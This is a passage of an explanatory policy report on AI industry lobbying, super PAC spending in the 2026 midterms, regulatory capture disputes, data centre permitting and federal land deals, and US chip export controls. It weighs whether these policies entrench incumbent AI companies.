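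Much more money went into elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, supports light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife are also among its largest donors.

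A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Anthropic contributed $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action, according to a news story republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

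Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Election filings show a smaller total for Leading the Future. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $75.1 million through the first quarter of 2026, two thirds of it from corporations. The difference may be pledges or money held by related groups. A third organisation, Innovation Council Action, shares the White House's deregulatory aims and promised to spend $100 million on the midterms, according to The Nation (2026).

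Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political contributions from AI companies, executives and investors, and compares the industry with oil and pharmaceuticals. But the total includes both networks, which spent much of their money fighting each other. By late June, the groups that wanted more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to a count cited by Fortune (2026).

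The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could say it had punished a legislator for regulating AI, but Lasher wasn't an obvious supporter of preemption.

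Stan reports that AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. In the closest races, most of the Republicans they supported lost. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He suggests the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left.

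Election results don't measure all of a committee's influence, because a legislator may drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, thinks that the cryptocurrency committees that served as a model for the AI ones get much of their power from this fear, and that their losses in November weakened it.

Incumbents, or people who had invested in them, paid for much of the campaigning on both sides, and no challenger spent a comparable amount. As R Street warned, companies that have not yet entered the market are underrepresented in politics. In this dispute, they relied largely on investors to speak for them.

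### Sacks's accusation

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, brought the charge of regulatory capture into the dispute over state AI laws on 14 October 2025, two weeks after California enacted SB 53. He was replying on X to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about Clark's fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a rush of state regulation that was damaging startups.

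Sacks overstated Anthropic's role in the state laws. Legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills by March 2025, on subjects from hiring to deepfakes, and the Colorado law that the administration later attacked grew out of worries about discrimination, not catastrophe. His claim was better supported if he meant only the frontier safety laws, since Anthropic had obtained major changes to SB 1047 and had endorsed SB 53.

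But those laws do the least harm to startups. Amodei made this point in his reply a week later, citing SB 53's revenue threshold. Developers below the threshold have only a few light duties, which are hardly a barrier to entry. A law on hiring tools would have been a better example for Sacks, though Anthropic had much less reason to want one.

His complaint about fear also applies to his own side. In its submission, OpenAI warned that autocratic Chinese AI could prevail over democratic AI, and supporters of preemption used that fear to seek an exemption from rules. Either fear may be justified, and both companies stood to gain from the policy they recommended.

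Andreessen Horowitz also makes the charge of regulatory capture. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the host describes the firm as trying to avoid capture that could "further entrench big tech incumbents". Many AI ethics scholars share Perault's belief that large companies shape rules to suit themselves, but they conclude that governments should regulate those companies more strictly and keep them out of drafting the rules. Perault wants Congress to leave model development mostly alone.

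The two sides disagree about what companies do when rules are weak. Perault expects startups to grow and challenge the incumbents, while the AI Now Institute and its allies expect the incumbents to use their existing advantages in money, data and computing power. Frontier AI was already concentrated in a few companies before any state regulated it, which is evidence for the second view, but the success of cheap open-weight models shows that challengers can do well in a lightly regulated market.

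The preemption campaign fits the definition of capture at least as well as Anthropic's support for SB 53. OpenAI asked the federal government to shield it from state laws aimed at companies like itself, and offered voluntary cooperation in return. Anthropic supported a law that imposed duties on itself and exempted most of its smaller competitors. Both companies were trying to influence their own regulation, but OpenAI's request is easier to explain by self-interest alone.

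### A European champion

In Europe, a challenger invoked the race. As EU negotiators debated the AI Act in 2023, Mistral, a Paris company founded that April, argued that the law should regulate particular uses of general-purpose models, not the models themselves. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, warned that strict rules could kill the company. Supporters of Mistral's position wanted a European champion able to compete with American and Chinese developers, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for general-purpose models.

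The negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached that December. They reserved the heaviest duties for the most powerful models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and exempted open models from some of the paperwork.

On 26 February 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Mistral would sell a new closed model through Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft would invest €15 million. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the law, said the story of a European champion now looked like a front for American technology companies.

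That goes further than the evidence. Investors had valued Mistral at about €2 billion in December, so Microsoft's €15 million bought a very small stake, much smaller than that of Andreessen Horowitz, which led the December round. A young company also has good commercial reasons to want a large distributor. But the deal did give an incumbent another model to sell, from the company that was supposed to be Europe's alternative.

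The exemption Mistral wanted would also have covered OpenAI, Google and every other incumbent selling models in Europe. A threshold could exempt a small European developer but not its largest competitors, and the negotiators adopted one for the heaviest duties.

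## Race arguments for public support: data centres, contracts and chip controls

Companies and officials also cite the race with China as a reason for government to help AI companies build. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate. Its main partners, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The money was private, but Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help them build quickly.

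In July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) warns that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. It says environmental permitting makes it almost impossible to build data centres fast enough. On the day the plan was published, President Trump signed an order on permits that revoked one President Biden had signed six days before leaving office. Biden's order had also offered federal sites for data centres.

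### Which steps the government shortened

The table combines the plan, the order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), and a law that Trump signed on 3 December 2026.

| Measure | Ordinary step it shortens or removes |
|---|---|
| New exclusions from environmental review | A full review for actions that normally have no significant effect |
| Presumption about federal loans and grants | A review triggered by the aid alone, if it covers less than half the project's cost |
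| One endangered-species consultation for ten years of common construction work | Separate consultations for each project |
| Possible nationwide water permit | A separate permit for each site, and notice to officials before building starts |
| Permitting law of December 2026 | Time to sue over energy projects, cut from five years to 150 days |

Under the loan presumption, a federal loan of $49 billion towards a $100 billion campus would probably not trigger an environmental review by itself.

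The order helps only large projects, because it defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An Nvidia H100 chip takes roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 100 megawatts would run about 70,000 of them. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour per chip, MiniMax's yearly research computing budget of $141 million would rent about 8,000 for a year. Unlike the thresholds in state safety laws, this one works against small companies, because it excludes anyone building a small data centre.

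Officials also have wide discretion over who gets federal land. The order requires competitive leasing on military bases, but for other sites the Interior and Energy departments consult industry and ask the Commerce Department which companies should get the land.

One attempt to approve a data centre quickly has already failed. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data centre on public land, near Boulder City, Nevada, after the city had refused to have the project on its own land. Groetzinger (2026), writing for a conservation group in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, says the bureau held no comment period and prepared no new environmental review, and instead amended its 2023 permission for a solar farm. In September an Interior Department appeals board suspended the approval, finding that officials had probably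 broken environmental law, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. The bureau then asked to withdraw the approval and reconsider it, so a proper review in June might have been quicker.

The December law went through Congress's usual slow process. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, reports that some version of it had stalled there for decades before the House passed it by 249 votes to 176. But people who object to a future project will have much less time to sue, with a new limit of 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

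Faster permits could help challengers, because the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power already have their sites. A local ban on new data centres protects those five from competitors that still need to build. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) cites a count of at least 106 data centres, worth about $198 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. But the new law won't remove this obstacle, because most data centres stand on private land, where state and local officials decide what gets built. The article quotes an economist who expects developers to offer towns more, such as roads or a new school, and the richest companies can best afford that.

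The Action Plan also told officials to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, along with the commission's past orders and settlements, and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* connects the review to the large technology companies then in disputes with the commission. The results so far don't show a general amnesty for those companies. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case over Prime subscriptions. That December the commission cited the plan when it removed a consumer protection by setting aside an order against Rytr, a small AI company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

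### Who received the land and the contracts

OpenAI has the largest known stake in a federal site. Forster (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease most of a planned campus at and around a former uranium plant in Piketon, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is the developer. The full campus would use 10 gigawatts, more than five times what OpenAI reported for all its computing in 2025. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that the lease runs for 20 years. Nvidia will back the financing of the first 5 gigawatts, supply all the chips and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

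Local government may help too. Draft terms from Pike County (2026) would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in return for payments of up to $1.5 billion. Whether this is a subsidy depends on how much tax the buildings would otherwise owe. The county asked for public comments before finalising the agreement, so a project in the race can still leave time for consultation.

ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the Energy Department chose the investment firm Brookfield to build a $100 billion, 1.8-gigawatt data centre campus at another former uranium plant, in Kentucky. Brookfield doesn't develop frontier models, so it could rent space to OpenAI's competitors.

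These sums are mostly private investment. The government provides land and speeds up projects, which is harder to price. But it has refused at least one kind of help. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centres, then withdrew the idea. David Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout, because if one frontier company failed, others would take its place.

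Defence contracts also went to the incumbents. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's was a prototype agreement, which is exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. The sums are small for these companies, at about 0.5 per cent of current yearly spending in Anthropic's case. Experience with classified work may matter more, because it helps a company win the next contract. But a contract gives little security, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

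Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared Pentagon cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion since 2022. The Action Plan recommends giving the military priority use of cloud companies' computers in a national emergency. That would make these companies more important to the government, and a challenger that rents computing power from them might lose it in an emergency.

### What reached challengers

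The plan supports open-weight models. It says startups can adapt them without depending on one supplier and universities need them for research. The race argument helped some challengers in this case. Semafor reports that American startups' use of DeepSeek's open model had disturbed officials, and the plan calls for leading American open models instead.

The White House plan's most useful proposal is for a spot market in computing power, where buyers could rent chips for immediate use, and a forward market, where they could fix a price for later use. Interconnects' *the white houses plan for open models* explains that a startup or laboratory that wants 1,000 chips at a low price often has to commit for two or three years. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, three years would cost about $53 million, even if the research needed the chips for only three months.

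A spot market needs spare chips, though. According to *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, customers with more money or longer contracts have almost always taken all of a new site's capacity by the time it opens. OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio is an extreme example.

The plan also supports the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* notes that the resource was still a pilot when the plan came out. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, less than 3 per cent of the planned investment in Kentucky.

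In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years to Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes open models. This is a large grant for academic research, but OpenAI spent more than three times as much in 2024 on the final training of its released models alone. According to Interconnects, a recent tax change that treats AI training as research spending mostly helps big companies.

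Open developers therefore received encouragement and modest grants, while incumbents received most of the largest site and several defence contracts. Incumbents also had the most money to invest, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But the plan seems unlikely to narrow the gap in computing power.

### AI Now's objection, and the case for scale

Just before the plan came out, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute predicted that whenever people asked about jobs, air, water or children, the answer would be "But what about China?" The institute says the same argument is used to deflect concerns about market power. If the public sees a few companies as national champions, officials may hesitate to sue them or break them up.

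The Kentucky project partly fits this description. Energy Secretary Chris Wright justified it as a way to win the AI race and promised thousands of jobs. In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the department expects about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $167 million invested. Officials have also used federal land partly to overcome local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). A survey cited by Liu and colleagues found that about three in five Americans don't want a new data centre in their community.

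Kak's prediction about jobs was too harsh, because the plan proposes retraining, apprenticeships and better data on displaced workers. The prediction about the environment was more accurate. The plan treats environmental rules mainly as a source of delay, and in the summer of 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency exempted some gas plants that power data centres from acid-rain rules. On market power, the plan recognises that small buyers struggle to rent computing power, but its main instruction to a competition regulator is to reconsider old cases.

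Supporters of large projects reply that if AI will decide military power, a country can't wait for hundreds of small companies to build what it needs. They add that one large site is easier to guard against spies than many small ones. Very few companies can promise to pay for gigawatts of computing over 20 years, so the government has few partners to choose from. On this view, concentration comes from the cost of the technology, and refusing to help the leading companies would only help China.

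This is a good reason to allow a large campus, but a weaker reason to give most of it to a single tenant. The company that builds a data centre does not have to be the one that trains models there, as Brookfield shows. The government could lease land on condition that the developer rents part of the site to other companies and universities. In Ohio, even 1 per cent of the campus would be 100 megawatts.

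The race also does not explain every shortcut. Power plants take years to build, and the Energy Department expects construction in Kentucky to finish in 2031. A two-month comment period would make little difference to that schedule, though years of litigation might delay it.

### Chip controls, where safety and race meet

The United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Anthropic supports these controls for reasons of safety and competition with China. Amodei writes that safety advocates wanted steps such as chip controls and transparency laws while the dangers were still unclear, because these steps kept options open. He also credits the chip controls with much of America's lead, and wants democracies to share chips with each other but deny them to adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this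 "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

The two grounds support each other. If chip controls lengthen America's lead, its labs can more easily slow down for safety. A longer lead also weakens the claim that America has no time to regulate.

Nvidia opposes the chip controls and, like Anthropic, recommends the policy that suits its business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the controls had failed, because they cost American companies sales and pushed Chinese ones to develop their own chips. That spring Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after losing the Chinese market for one of its products.

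On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Congress did not vote on it. Three days later he signed the order against state AI laws, citing a race with adversaries. These decisions are hard to reconcile if the race is too close for American companies to spend time complying with state laws. Defenders of the sales say they keep China dependent on American chips. That strategy would take years to work, and Congress could write proper rules in that time.

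Chip controls help American labs because foreign rivals have less computing power, and because chips that can't go to China may be available at home. Any extra supply at home also helps American challengers to the largest labs. In 2025 the Senate approved a rule that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Amazon and Microsoft supported the rule, Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final defence bill.

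Chip controls hurt Chinese challengers the most. If the controls raised the price of computing by half, for example, MiniMax could buy a third less with the same budget. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have stayed close behind the best closed ones. This could mean the controls do little, or that Chinese labs would have caught up without them.

Some American companies may lose as well. A startup that builds on a Chinese open-weight model gets a weaker product if the model's developer can't obtain chips. Anthropic supports both chip controls and state transparency laws, but the charge of entrenchment fits chip controls better. They deny foreign competitors chips they need, with no threshold to protect small companies. The controls may still be justified if the military danger is as great as Amodei thinks.

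### How a grant differs from a barrier

Chip controls hold competitors back, while land and contracts help the companies that receive them. Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power and a challenger has 10. A barrier that takes 5 units from the challenger leaves the leader with 20 times as much as the challenger. A grant that gives the leader another 100 units produces the same ratio, but the challenger keeps all 10 units. Customers may also gain from the grant, since the leader can serve more of them or charge less.

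Stigler noted that newcomers can share in a subsidy. This gives some protection against entrenchment when anyone can apply for the money, but much less when the government hands out something scarce, such as a large site with a grid connection. If a challenger needed the same site, the grant is also a barrier to entry.

A grant can also be harder to undo than a licensing rule. If Congress repeals the rule, newcomers can enter, but a company that has built a data centre on a 20-year lease will keep its advantage long after the government stops helping. The time to protect challengers is therefore before officials sign the lease, when they can still require open bidding or reserve some of the capacity for smaller companies.
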